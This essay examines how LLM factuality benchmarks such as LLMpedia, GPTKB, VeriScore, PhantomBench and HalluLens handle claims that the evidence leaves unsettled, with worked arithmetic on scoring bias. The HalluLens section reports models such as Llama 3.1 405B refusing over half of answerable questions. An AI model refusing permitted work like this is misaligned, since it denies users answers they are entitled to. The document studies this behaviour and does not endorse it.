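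### Whether unsettled claims are inventions

Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a model's "dominant failure is silence, not error". Refuted claims remain rare at every distance from Bush, while unsettled claims increase with distance. In their view, the model does not make more false statements about distant subjects; external evidence does not cover the model's knowledge of them. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that an unsettled claim could be either obscure knowledge or a plausible hallucination.

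The data support the cautious statement, because documents rarely contradict an invention. For example, the first GPTKB gave the cartoonist Jorge Cham a wife whom Hu and colleagues say the model made up. A web page is unlikely to deny that he is married to a woman who doesn't exist, so a judge following LLMpedia's rule has to mark the claim as unsettled unless a page names his actual wife. This will happen more often with subjects that have less written about them.

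Suppose that a share *p* of the claims is true, that the evidence supports a share *a* of the true claims, and that it contradicts a share *b* of the false ones. If the judge makes no mistakes, then:

> Supported rate = *pa*
>
> Refuted rate = (1 − *p*)*b*

The unsettled rate is whatever remains, so it adds no information. That leaves two equations for three unknowns, and very different values of *p* fit the same results. Here are two ways to obtain LLMpedia's figures for subjects with a Wikipedia page:

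| | Few inventions | Many inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that are true (*p*) | 95% | 75% |
| True claims that the evidence supports (*a*) | 72% | 91.2% |
| False claims that the evidence contradicts (*b*) | 24% | 4.8% |
| Supported rate | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| Refuted rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The trend with distance is just as ambiguous. Suppose that 4% of the claims one link from Bush are false and that Wikipedia contradicts half of the false ones. The refuted rate is then 2%. Suppose also that 20% of the claims six links away are false, but that Wikipedia's shorter articles there contradict only one in twenty of the false ones. The refuted rate is then 1%. Both rates match the published ones, even though false claims are five times as common six links away.

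LLMpedia's refuted rate also seems to depend heavily on how the judge treats silence. Both versions of the paper include articles by Llama-3.3-70B on Ancient Babylon, checked against Wikipedia:

| | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 73% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| Current version | 69% | 3% | 28% |

The samples differ in size, but the articles have almost the same average length in both versions, which suggests that the verdicts changed more than the text did. This pattern would appear if the judge had sometimes marked claims as contradicted when the evidence didn't mention them, and later stopped. If that is what happened, the new verdicts fit the evidence better, but the claims are no more accurate than before.

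Comparing models on shared subjects is a better test of the coverage explanation, because the judge had the same Wikipedia articles for every model. If unsettled claims came only from gaps in Wikipedia, the models should have had similar supported rates, but Llama's was 9.5 points below GPT-5-mini's. Refuted claims probably explain only a small part of this difference. In the current results on Ancient Babylon, for instance, Llama's refuted rate is about 2.5 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, and its unsettled rate is nearly 10 points higher. The more likely explanation is that Llama makes up more claims and that most of these count as unsettled. It could instead be stating more true facts that Wikipedia omits, but it is less accurate than GPT-5-mini on claims that can be settled.

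An experiment in the first version also suggests this. When GPT-5-mini wrote a fact sheet with confidence scores before writing an article, its unsettled rate fell from 6.0% to 3.4%, while its refuted rate fell only from 4.5% to 3.6%. Wikipedia was no more complete than before, so some of the unsettled claims must have depended on how the model wrote. Those claims may still have been true, since the fact sheet may have steered the model towards better-known facts, and the sampled articles may have covered different subjects.

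There is also good evidence that many unsettled claims are true. Web pages confirmed five of the six claims about the computational linguistics meeting that could not be settled from Wikipedia. Web evidence is thin even for famous subjects. In the first version's test on the most-edited Wikipedia topics, web pages supported 73.7% of GPT-5-mini's claims, while Wikipedia supported 84.0% of the claims in the same articles. So at least some of the 42.8% of claims in the random sample that could not be settled from the web were unsettled because the search was weak.

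Incomplete coverage and invention probably both contribute, but LLMpedia's verdicts cannot show how much each does. The low refuted rate does show that GPT-5-mini seldom contradicts the documents the judge reads, which matters to someone who asks mainly about facts an encyclopedia would contain.

### The comparison with MMLU

Saeed and Razniewski contrast the supported rate of 68.4% with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic fields, on which flagship models score above 90%. They attribute the gap of more than 21 points to availability bias. They are right that a fixed set of questions misses much of what a model might say, but the size of the gap does not measure how much the questions miss.

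Neither LLMpedia's supported rate nor its settled precision can be soundly compared with MMLU scores, because MMLU has an answer key for every question and so has no unsettled answers. The supported rate counts unsettled claims as false. If about 71% of the unsettled claims in the Wikipedia sample were true, the model's accuracy on those subjects would be 90% and the gap would disappear. Using settled precision instead would make LLMpedia's figure 97.1%, and GPT-5-mini would appear to do better at writing encyclopedia articles than flagship models do on MMLU.

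The tasks also differ. A model taking MMLU picks from a few options and can score points by guessing, while a model writing an article has to produce each fact itself but can choose which facts to include. MMLU tests reasoning as well as recall, with questions on subjects such as mathematics. The figure of over 90% also describes flagship models in general, not GPT-5-mini.

A comparison within LLMpedia avoids most of these problems, because the same model wrote the articles on the most-edited topics and on the random subjects, and the same judge checked both sets against Wikipedia. The supported rate was 86.0% for the most-edited topics and 68.4% for the random subjects. This is better evidence that testing on famous subjects overstates a model's accuracy, although part of the difference arises because Wikipedia's articles on famous topics are longer.

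### Why GPTKB v1.5 has a higher false rate

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to produce 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects, only 43% of which were in Wikidata. In an automatic check of 1,000 random triples, 19.5% were false, about 16 times LLMpedia's refuted rate of 1.2%. A difference in ability is unlikely to explain such a gap, because GPT-4.1, though older than GPT-5-mini, was one of the strongest models available in the summer of 2025.

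Three releases of GPTKB show how much the procedure matters. The table gives the results of the automatic checks. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the latest release, GPTKB 2.0.

| | First GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Subjects in Wikidata | 37% | 43% | 63% |
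| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible | 1% | (not used) | 1.2% |
| False | 7% | 19.5% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 has a higher false rate than GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. Its settled precision, calculated from the true and false triples, is also slightly lower, at about 79% compared with 82%. Even so, GPT-4.1 is unlikely to contain less factual knowledge, especially since its share of true triples is more than twice as high.

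The labels are one likely cause. In the first GPTKB, the judge read five search snippets for each triple and could mark it as true, plausible, implausible or false. It marked 61% of the triples "plausible", including much of what the snippets did not settle. GPTKB v1.5 has only the labels true, plausible and false, with no specific label for triples that the evidence doesn't address. A judge that finds nothing about a triple must choose "plausible" or "false", and the small share of plausible triples in v1.5 suggests that it often chose "false". LLMpedia's instructions rule out choosing "false" only because no evidence was found.

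Ambiguous names are another cause. A triple such as (Munich, director, Steven Spielberg) is true of the film *Munich* but looks false if Munich is read as the city. GPTKB 1.5 identifies subjects only by name, while GPTKB 2.0 gives each subject a short description. In *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) tested the judge without these descriptions. The share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. The triples had not changed, so about 7 points of the false rate in that test came purely from missing context. This is less of a problem for LLMpedia's judge because the claims come from an article that identifies its subject.

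How each study treats subjects without evidence probably matters too. LLMpedia leaves them out of its rates, but Hu and colleagues don't mention doing so for GPTKB v1.5. When they checked the subjects themselves, 11.3% were unverifiable. If the judge marked most triples about such subjects as false, those triples could account for more than half of the 19.5%, although some might also be among the triples with ambiguous names.

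Some of the triples judged false in GPTKB v1.5 are surely real errors. Hu and colleagues also checked 100 triples by hand and found 75% true and 14% false, so the automatic judge was only somewhat too harsh. But missing context may affect human checkers too. During the development of GPTKB 2.0, human checkers found 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true without descriptions of the subjects, compared with 94.5% in the final check, with descriptions. The samples were different, but the gap is similar to the one for the automatic judge.

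GPTKB 2.0 lends some support to Saeed and Razniewski's optimistic reading of LLMpedia. Its judge, an agent that can search the web for each triple, confirmed over 90% of them. This suggests that a more thorough search could settle many of the claims that LLMpedia leaves open. But GPT-5.1 is a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, and a short triple is easier to get right than a detailed sentence. In the human check, 4 of 200 triples were false, compared with 5 of 1,000 in the automatic check. Both counts are small, but the difference could mean that the automatic judge misses some errors.

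Hu and colleagues also checked whether the subjects in GPTKB 2.0 exist. Human checkers verified 96.0% of a random sample but only 90.5% of subjects not in Wikidata. They found no supporting evidence for 2.0% of the random sample and 4.6% of the subjects outside Wikidata. Some of these subjects are presumably invented, but checkers would also find no evidence for a real person about whom nobody has published anything.

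## The same answers scored against different evidence

LLMpedia and GPTKB differ in their models, text and checking procedures, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the evidence. An evaluator can measure that effect by keeping a model's answers fixed and changing only the documents the checker reads, or only the rule for claims the documents don't settle. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with Wikipedia, the same biographies scored about 20 points lower.

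### Rules for claims that the evidence does not mention

FActScore counts a claim as an error if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. SAFE, a method that Jerry Wei and colleagues released in 2024, applies the same rule to evidence from Google. As Song and colleagues describe it, SAFE splits an answer into claims, rewrites vague references such as pronouns, removes claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and searches Google for evidence on the rest.

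Both methods can penalise statements that nobody could look up. SAFE's procedure extracted the claim "My grandpa assembled a TV" from one text, and no web page is likely to confirm that even if it is true. VeriScore drops such claims before searching. Three raters compared SAFE's and VeriScore's lists of claims and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgements. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

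VeriScore's filter solves only part of the problem, because ten search results may not settle a claim that is checkable in principle. Song and colleagues examined 40 claims from GPT-4o's answers that VeriScore had marked unsupported, and found no direct evidence against them. One was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. Claims like this one are common in explanatory answers, where they averaged 12 words, compared with 7 in FActScore's biographies. Longer claims are more likely to be left unsettled, so counting unsettled claims as errors probably lowers the scores of explanations more than those of biographies.

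Three-verdict schemes, such as the one Saeed and Razniewski use for LLMpedia, give unsettled claims a separate label, but this doesn't guarantee a different headline score. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) uses three verdicts but still defines precision as supported claims divided by all claims.

Scores also depend on how irrelevant claims are counted. Min and colleagues had annotators label some claims irrelevant but, judging by their published figures, kept these claims in the total as if they were errors. Leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%.

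### The case for counting unsettled claims as errors

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) compares verification to a statistical test. A checker should not accept a claim until the evidence establishes it. This rule is sensible for deciding whether to rely on a claim but poor for estimating how many claims are true, because failing to establish a claim doesn't show that it is false.

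A better argument for the strict rule is that it penalises invented details that can't be checked. Suppose a model added ten invented details about Ilse Brandt's private life to her biography, and no document mentioned any of them. The biography's settled precision would stay at 86%, while its supported rate would fall from 60% to 30%. A developer who trained models to maximise settled precision would have no reason to discourage such inventions.

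The price of the strict rule is a downward bias. Suppose again that a share *p* of the claims is true and that the checker accepts a share *a* of the true ones. It also accepts a share *f* of the false ones, because a source is wrong or the checker misreads it. Then:

> Supported rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*
>
> Supported rate − *p* = (1 − *p*)*f* − *p*(1 − *a*)

The last term is the share of all claims that are true but not counted as supported. With a perfect checker and correct sources, *f* is zero, so the supported rate cannot exceed the true share. In practice *f* is above zero but often small, because few documents happen to support a made-up claim. If 80% of the claims are true and the checker accepts 70% of the true ones and 2% of the false ones, the supported rate is 56.4%, nearly 24 points below the true share.

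The rechecks of unsupported claims from FActScore and WildHallucinations show that some true claims do lose credit, but they don't fix how many.

### Biographies checked on the web and in Wikipedia

Amatya and colleagues tested five training methods meant to make models more factual. They applied each one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had the trained models and the untrained original write biographies, and scored the results with VeriScore. They then rechecked the same claims with the same checking model, using the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The comparison covers 489 people who had a Wikipedia article.

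The untrained model's average supported rate fell from 35.1% with web search to 14.0% with Wikipedia, and the rates for the trained models that wrote long answers also fell by about 20 points. The untrained model's biographies contained about 28 claims each, of which web search supported 12.0 on average and Wikipedia supported 5.5. Web search also supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia did, but Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search did. About seven claims per biography therefore counted as correct with web search and wrong with Wikipedia.

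The ranking of the methods changed as well. Models trained with FLAME or FactGRPO scored about a point below the untrained model on web evidence but above it on Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's advantage was statistically significant. The web scores were close enough that some reordering is unsurprising, but a developer who used only Wikipedia would report an improvement that doesn't appear on web evidence.

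The search method, as well as thin articles, could have contributed to the 20-point fall. Amatya and colleagues searched each article by keyword in 25-word passages, which can miss relevant text. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compares search methods on claims for which Wikipedia is known to contain the evidence. Keyword search alone found complete evidence for 43 of 66 claims, and it lost the evidence for 11 claims that a hybrid search kept. The verdicts from keyword search were no less accurate overall, so losing evidence doesn't always change the result. An agent that could search repeatedly found complete evidence for 48 of the 66 claims but included it in its final selection for only 43.

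Off-topic claims explain another part of the fall. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. Web pages readily support claims such as "Garden designers consider the climate when designing gardens", and more than 93% of the answer's claims counted as supported. The article about Suarez is unlikely to confirm any of them. But an automatic relevance check removed only about 1.4 supported claims per answer from the untrained model's biographies, so off-topic claims can account for perhaps a fifth of the seven that lost support.

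Results from Jafari and colleagues show how low a score can fall when the evidence is thin. They gave six models the 183 biography prompts from FActScore and checked the answers against passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Precision ranged from 6.3% to 14.1%. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.3%, whereas human annotators using Wikipedia had given the much older ChatGPT 58.3% for biographies of the same people. GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be that much less accurate than the older model.

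A more likely explanation is that the retrieved passages contained too little information. They yielded an average of 11.4 distinct facts per person, while the models wrote 2.5 to 3.3 times as many claims. If each fact could support only one claim, even a perfectly accurate biography would have scored at most about 30% to 40%. This ceiling is rough because one fact can sometimes support several claims. Still, it shows that the score depended heavily on how much text the search returned.

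### When the checker misses evidence

Amatya and colleagues also had two members of their team label 300 claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The annotators read up to ten search results for each claim and could call the evidence inconclusive, which counted as unsupported. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims they both labelled. Where they agreed, they found support in the search results for 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but also for 35% of those it had rejected.

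These errors pull the score down because wrong rejections far outnumber wrong acceptances. If the same rates held for all of the untrained model's biography claims, the share with support in the search results would be:

> 0.97 × 35.1% + 0.35 × 64.9% = 57%

This is about 22 points above the reported score. At these rates, the two kinds of mistake would cancel out only for a score of about 92%. The 57% is an illustration rather than an estimate, because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, over-represented irrelevant ones, and included claims from six versions of the model. Claims on which the annotators agreed may also be easier to judge than the rest.

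Fixing the checker would not remove all of the downward bias. The annotators used only the search results, so they labeled a true claim unsupported if no result mentioned it.

A different checker can also change the result when the evidence stays the same. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, a search feature that summarises Reddit comments. They took 2,000 claims from its answers and gave two checkers the same evidence for each claim: the comments quoted in the answer, other comments listed as sources, and the eight most similar comments from the rest of the retrieved discussions. MiniCheck, a model built to compare claims with documents, found no support for 28.8% of the claims, compared with 11.0% for GPT-4o-mini.

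| | GPT-4o-mini: supported | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **MiniCheck: supported** | 68.9% | 2.3% |
| **MiniCheck: unsupported** | 20.1% | 8.7% |

One checker found 71.2% of the claims supported, and the other found 89.0%. Both rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%, but the true rate of unsupported claims could fall outside this range because both checkers can make the same mistake. Goyal and colleagues therefore decline to treat either checker as authoritative. Both checkers found the highest share of unsupported claims in answers about finance (37.5% and 13.5%), so some comparisons may hold with either checker even when the percentages differ.

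The audit measures support in Reddit comments rather than truth, so a summary that repeats a commenter's mistake passes.

Scoring conventions can matter as much as the checker. FAITH, another of the five training methods, produced a model that often answered in a word or two. Many of its answers to a set of general instructions contained no claims, and Amatya and colleagues gave those answers a precision of zero. Leaving them out raises the model's average precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

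### Having a source is not the same as having an answer

More careful checking does not necessarily settle every claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built JSFactCheckBench from 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, generated 170 answers, which the team split into 1,913 claims. For each claim, the team collected up to ten web pages from approved domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. Three professional annotators then read the pages and judged the claim.

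If one annotator found evidence that settled a claim and the others didn't, the settled verdict took precedence. The unsettled claims are therefore mostly ones that none of the three could settle. Another 175 claims were opinions, conditional statements or other text that cannot be true or false. The table leaves these out and groups the remaining 1,738 by their relation to the question:

| | Direct answers | Related details | Irrelevant claims | All |
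|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 250 | 625 | 54 | 929 |
| Refuted | 70 | 172 | 8 | 250 |
| Unsettled | 140 | 345 | 74 | 559 |
| Accuracy if unsettled claims are dropped | 78.1% | 78.4% | 87.1% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy if unsettled claims count as errors | 54.3% | 54.7% | 39.7% | 53.5% |
| Accuracy if unsettled claims count as true | 84.8% | 84.9% | 94.1% | 85.6% |

Of the 1,179 settled claims, 929 (78.8%) were supported. The other 559 claims were not settled. If the settled verdicts are right, the models' accuracy on all 1,738 claims is between 53.5% (929/1,738), if every unsettled claim is false, and 85.6% ((929 + 559)/1,738), if every unsettled claim is true. Niwa and colleagues write that roughly one in five verifiable claims is incorrect. That describes the settled claims, of which 21% were refuted, but the error rate among all 1,738 could be anywhere from 14.4% to 46.5%.

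The rule for unsettled claims can also reverse a comparison, even when the claims, evidence and verdicts stay the same. Irrelevant claims look more accurate than direct answers if the evaluator drops unsettled claims (87.1% against 78.1%), but much less accurate if the evaluator counts unsettled claims as errors (39.7% against 54.3%).

A lack of web pages does not explain the 559 unsettled claims, since only 2 of the 1,913 claims had no page to read and the average claim had 9.42. A page can discuss a person at length without giving the minute of their birth, which is needed to check the annotation guidelines' example claim that "Ohtani" was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994.

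Some of the missing answers may be on pages that the rules excluded. The team skipped PDF files, which can be too long to annotate, and two fact-checking sites, whose articles might have given away the verdict. These exclusions are reasonable, but they can leave a claim unsettled even though the evidence to settle it exists.

The guidelines treat negative claims differently. For example, annotators mark as supported the claim that Japan's weather agency has *not* announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024 if they find no such announcement. This is reasonable for a public agency, which would normally publish a warning. It would be risky to apply the same rule to the claim that a village doctor has not been sued, because the lack of any report of a lawsuit is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Counting missing evidence as support can also raise a score, so the downward bias depends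 on what kinds of claims a model makes.

### Why the two errors need not cancel

An evaluator who drops undocumented subjects and counts unsettled claims about the others as errors makes two mistakes in opposite directions. With *c*, *A*₁ and *A*₀ as before, let *a* be the share of true claims about documented subjects that the checker accepts. If it accepts no false claims, then:

> Reported score − true accuracy = (1 − *c*)(*A*₁ − *A*₀) − *A*₁(1 − *a*)

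The first term comes from the missing subjects and the second from the missing evidence. With the earlier figures (70% coverage and accuracies of 90% and 60%), the two errors cancel only if the checker accepts exactly 90% of the true claims. If it accepts 98%, the score is about 7 points too high, and if it accepts 60%, the score is 27 points too low.

Coverage and *a* can differ because coverage depends on whether a subject has any usable document, while *a* depends on how many of the model's claims the documents contain and how well the checker finds them. JSFactCheckBench has nearly complete page coverage, but a large share of claims remain unsettled. A quiz has the opposite problem, because it has a stored answer to every question but leaves out subjects for which nobody could write one.

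Changing the source can affect both terms. An evaluator who accepts only Wikipedia drops more subjects than one who accepts the whole web, and finds support for fewer claims about those who remain. Amatya and colleagues measured the second effect at about 20 points. Their comparison did not measure the effect of dropping subjects, because everyone in it had a Wikipedia article.

Even if the errors cancelled on average, they could still distort a ranking. Models X and Y from the earlier example had true accuracies of 76.4% and 82.6% over all subjects, but X did better on the documented ones, 92% to 88%. Suppose that X mostly repeats well-known facts and the checker accepts 95% of its true claims, while Y includes more obscure details and the checker accepts only 75% of its true claims. X's reported score is then 87.4%, 11 points too high, and Y's is 66.0%, nearly 17 points too low. These errors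 largely offset each other in the average of the two scores, but they add up in the difference between them, turning Y's true lead of 6 points into a deficit of 21.

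## Tests that need no documents about the subject

To grade an answer about a village doctor whom no web page mentions, an evaluator has to learn the truth some other way. Researchers have tried four methods. The first is to invent a subject, so that they know there is nothing true to say about it. The second is to ask the model the same question several times and look for contradictions. The third is to take the answers from an official table that lists every country, county or court case, famous or not. The fourth is to ask the person the model has described. Only the fourth can grade free descriptions of undocumented people, and few studies have used it.

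### Invented subjects

If a festival has never existed, an evaluator can mark any answer that describes it as real as wrong without looking anything up. *PhantomBench*, by Haeji Jung and Hila Gonen, applies this idea to 62,411 invented names, including 36,901 technical terms from medicine, science and law. The other 25,510 are names of events, places and creative works.

The names have to sound real, so a program builds them from pieces of real ones. For terms, it splices words such as "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term with spliced words or words from other terms, which can turn "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". For events, it takes a phrase common in real names, such as "Battle for", and adds a rarer word from other names, such as "Wagner". Finally, it discards any new name that occurs in Dolma, a collection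 of web pages, books, papers and other text with over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

The models then answer questions about whether the thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checks whether each response is an abstention, which can mean admitting ignorance, asking for context, suggesting a misspelling or openly guessing from the parts of the name. Any other response counts as a hallucination, because there is no fact to get right.

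Six small open models had an average hallucination rate of 16.2% when asked whether the thing exists and 33.4% when asked what it means. The models differed far more than the questions did, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows hallucination rates on two smaller samples, one of 1,060 terms and one of 1,200 events, places and works:

| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
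|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, terms | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, events and others | 29.3% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, terms | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, events and others | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, terms | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, events and others | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |

GPT-OSS 20B (at its low reasoning setting) rarely confirmed that an invented event was real, but it usually answered when asked where the event took place, which assumes that the event happened. A test with only existence questions would therefore miss most of this model's fabrications.

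Larger and more specialised models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version. A model specialised in law hallucinated more than its general counterpart (90% against 64%), while one of two medical models hallucinated much less than its own (47% against 90%). None of these models is recent, and none could search the web. The test's builders noticed that commercial chatbots with search often decline to answer questions about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing.

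Abstaining responses weren't always accurate either. In the manual check, 11 of the 23 that made specific claims contained errors.

The label "non-existent" is also uncertain, because it means only that a name does not occur in Dolma, whose text ends in 2023. "Entermolecule chemistry" is surely not a real field, but the list also includes a "Dock Hill miners' strike", and a small strike by that name could have happened without being mentioned in a collection of web text. The rule counts any undocumented event as non-existent, so a model that described one correctly would lose marks.

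Other names, such as "levamisole dermatitis", have an obvious meaning even if nobody has used them. Levamisole is a real drug with known side effects on the skin, so a model could reasonably explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. Without a caveat, that answer counts as a hallucination. Such cases are probably uncommon, since the program combines words at random. The human check of the names doesn't confirm that they are uncommon, because the two raters judged how plausible and specific the names sounded, not whether they had real counterparts.

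### Models that refuse too much

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test about invented subjects. Bang and colleagues guard against this in HalluLens by pairing such a test with questions the model should be able to answer.

One test uses 8,000 made-up names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". The names were made by swapping words between real names, then checked against databases of species and drugs. The test also uses 1,950 businesses, events and products invented by language models, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. A web search was used to check that nothing with those names exists. This check has the same weakness as the search in Dolma, since a small bookshop can exist without a web page.

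The companion task has 5,000 short questions written from Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over ten levels of page importance. Here a refusal counts against the model, because its training data probably included the page.

| | Refused Wikipedia questions | Wrong when it answered | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 11.5% | 2.3% |
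| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 81.2% | 94.7% | 78.0% |

Llama 3.1 405B rejected most of the invented names but also refused more than half of the questions about real Wikipedia pages. Claude 3 Sonnet refused those questions just as often, yet it described 60% of the invented species and medicines as if they were real, so its refusals did little to separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

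All 13 models in the study accepted more of the invented species and medicines than of the invented businesses, events and products. The results table shows this clearly, though it contradicts the paper's text. This pattern may arise because a swapped Latin name consists of parts the model has seen before. Whatever the cause, a model's score depends heavily on how the evaluator makes up the names.

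HalluLens also has a task that asks for long answers about Wikipedia topics. The task excludes the five least important levels of pages because Bang and colleagues expected models to refuse so many questions about them that there would be too little text to grade. So even a test suite designed to study the limits of a model's knowledge leaves out obscure subjects when it grades long answers.

Evaluators can also invent a fact about a real subject. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked models about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and about the year in which a court overruled a decision that was never overruled. Llama 2 did very well, but often by saying that a real case or judge did not exist. The scoring counted this as a success because the model had rejected the false premise.

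Newer models distinguish, to some extent, between questions with a false premise and questions that have an answer. In *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a geography test, Qwen3.5-27B declined 85.7% of false-premise questions and 13.6% of comparable answerable ones. Gemini 3 Flash declined 63.2% and 33.9%, respectively. Both models were given retrieved evidence, so these rates don't show how they behave from memory.

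### From invented subjects to rare ones

Results on invented subjects would be more useful if they predicted how models treat real subjects that few people have written about. *PhantomBench* tests this using real names that occur either at most 15 times ("rare") or at least 500 times ("common") in Dolma. It compares abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four types of question and two kinds of name. Abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare names and 0.322 with abstention on common names.

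The builders conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones. The correlations support this for comparisons between models, since a model that abstains a lot on invented names will probably abstain a lot on rare ones too. But they don't show that a model abstains equally often on both. If one model abstained on 80% of invented names and 50% of rare ones, and another on 60% and 30%, the correlation would be perfect despite a gap of 30 points. Fan and colleagues found such a gap for artworks and research papers. Each model also appears in eight of the 64 settings, so the settings provide less evidence than 64 independent comparisons would.

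The test measures abstention, not accuracy. A model that declines to describe a real but rare disease may be failing to use what it knows. If it describes the disease, the test doesn't show whether the description is right. The rare names also came from sources such as Wikidata and medical datasets, so all had some documentation.

An abstention rate can still limit *A*₀, the accuracy on undocumented subjects, if the evaluator assumes that the model answers questions about undocumented and invented people at the same rate. In the earlier example of 100 people, the model was right about 63 of the 70 documented ones. Suppose it answers 35% of questions about invented people, and answers at the same rate for the 30 undocumented people. It then answers about 10.5 of those 30 questions, so its overall accuracy is at most 73.5%, compared with the upper bound of 93% that holds without the assumption.

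But the assumption could easily be wrong, because a real doctor may have left some trace in the training data, which would make the model more willing to answer and perhaps right more often. *PhantomBench* can't supply the 35% either, because its builders excluded people to protect privacy.

### Asking the same question more than once

A language model that has learned where Marie Curie was born should name the same city every time it is asked. If it has not learned where a village doctor trained, it may answer Lyon once and Paris the next time. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, uses this difference to look for errors. The method samples several answers to the same request and checks whether the others support each sentence of the first. It needs no documents about the subject, so it can be applied to both Curie and the doctor.

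Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed a related measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They first group the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw" count as the same answer. If a share *pᵢ* of the answers falls into group *i*, then:

> Semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Ten answers that all name Warsaw have an entropy of 0. If five answers say the doctor trained in Lyon, three say Paris and two say Geneva, the entropy is about 1.03 (using natural logarithms). A high value suggests the model is making the answer up.

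To estimate an error rate from entropy, an evaluator needs graded answers that show how often the model is wrong at each level of entropy. Those answers are normally about documented subjects, and the relationship between entropy and error may differ for undocumented ones.

Dahl and colleagues were unwilling to assume that a model's consistency tracks its accuracy. On legal questions with known answers, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points for GPT-4 and 42 for Llama 2, and all four models tested were overconfident. For questions without a recorded answer, such as the central holding of a case (the legal rule it established), they therefore relied only on contradictions between a model's answers. They asked each model the same question twice, with some randomness in its output, and GPT-4 judged whether the two answers contradicted each other. It found contradictions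 for at least 59% of the questions about a case's core legal issue and 63% of those about its central holding.

Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so contradictions give a lower limit on error. The size of this limit depends on what counts as an error. Dahl and colleagues treat the contradiction rate itself as the minimum hallucination rate. This is correct if a question counts as a failure whenever either answer is wrong. A user who asks only once needs a different figure. Let *p* be the probability that a single answer is right and *q* the contradiction rate. Both answers are right with probability *p*², and a contradiction is possible only when they are not both right:

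> *q* ≤ 1 − *p*², so *p* ≤ √(1 − *q*)

With *q* = 63%, *p* is at most 61%, so at least 39% of single answers were wrong. The same limit applies to average accuracy when some questions are harder than others. The limit assumes that GPT-4 recognised contradictions correctly. The models in the study are from 2023, so the figure is out of date, but the reasoning applies to any model.

The true error rate can be higher than this method measures, because a model can repeat the same falsehood. When Dahl and colleagues asked what happened after a Supreme Court decision, GPT-4 tended to say that the litigation ended there, although many such cases go back to a lower court. Its answers were consistent, so the test missed the error, and GPT-4's error rate on this task looked unusually low.

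Consistent errors may be especially common for obscure people. A model with no information about a person tends to give a typical answer, as in Badhe and colleagues' example of the eighteenth-century French peasant. If it gives that answer every time, the contradiction rate is zero even if many of the people were weavers or priests. Developers can also reduce the randomness in word selection, which can lower the rate without improving accuracy.

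Rewording the question catches some errors that repetition misses. GPT-OSS 20B seldom confirmed that an invented event existed, but when asked where the event took place, it gave a location 80% of the time, so it must have contradicted itself on most of the names. Dahl and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models whether a legal case was real. The models did well on real cases partly because they tended to say yes to invented ones too.

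### Official registers

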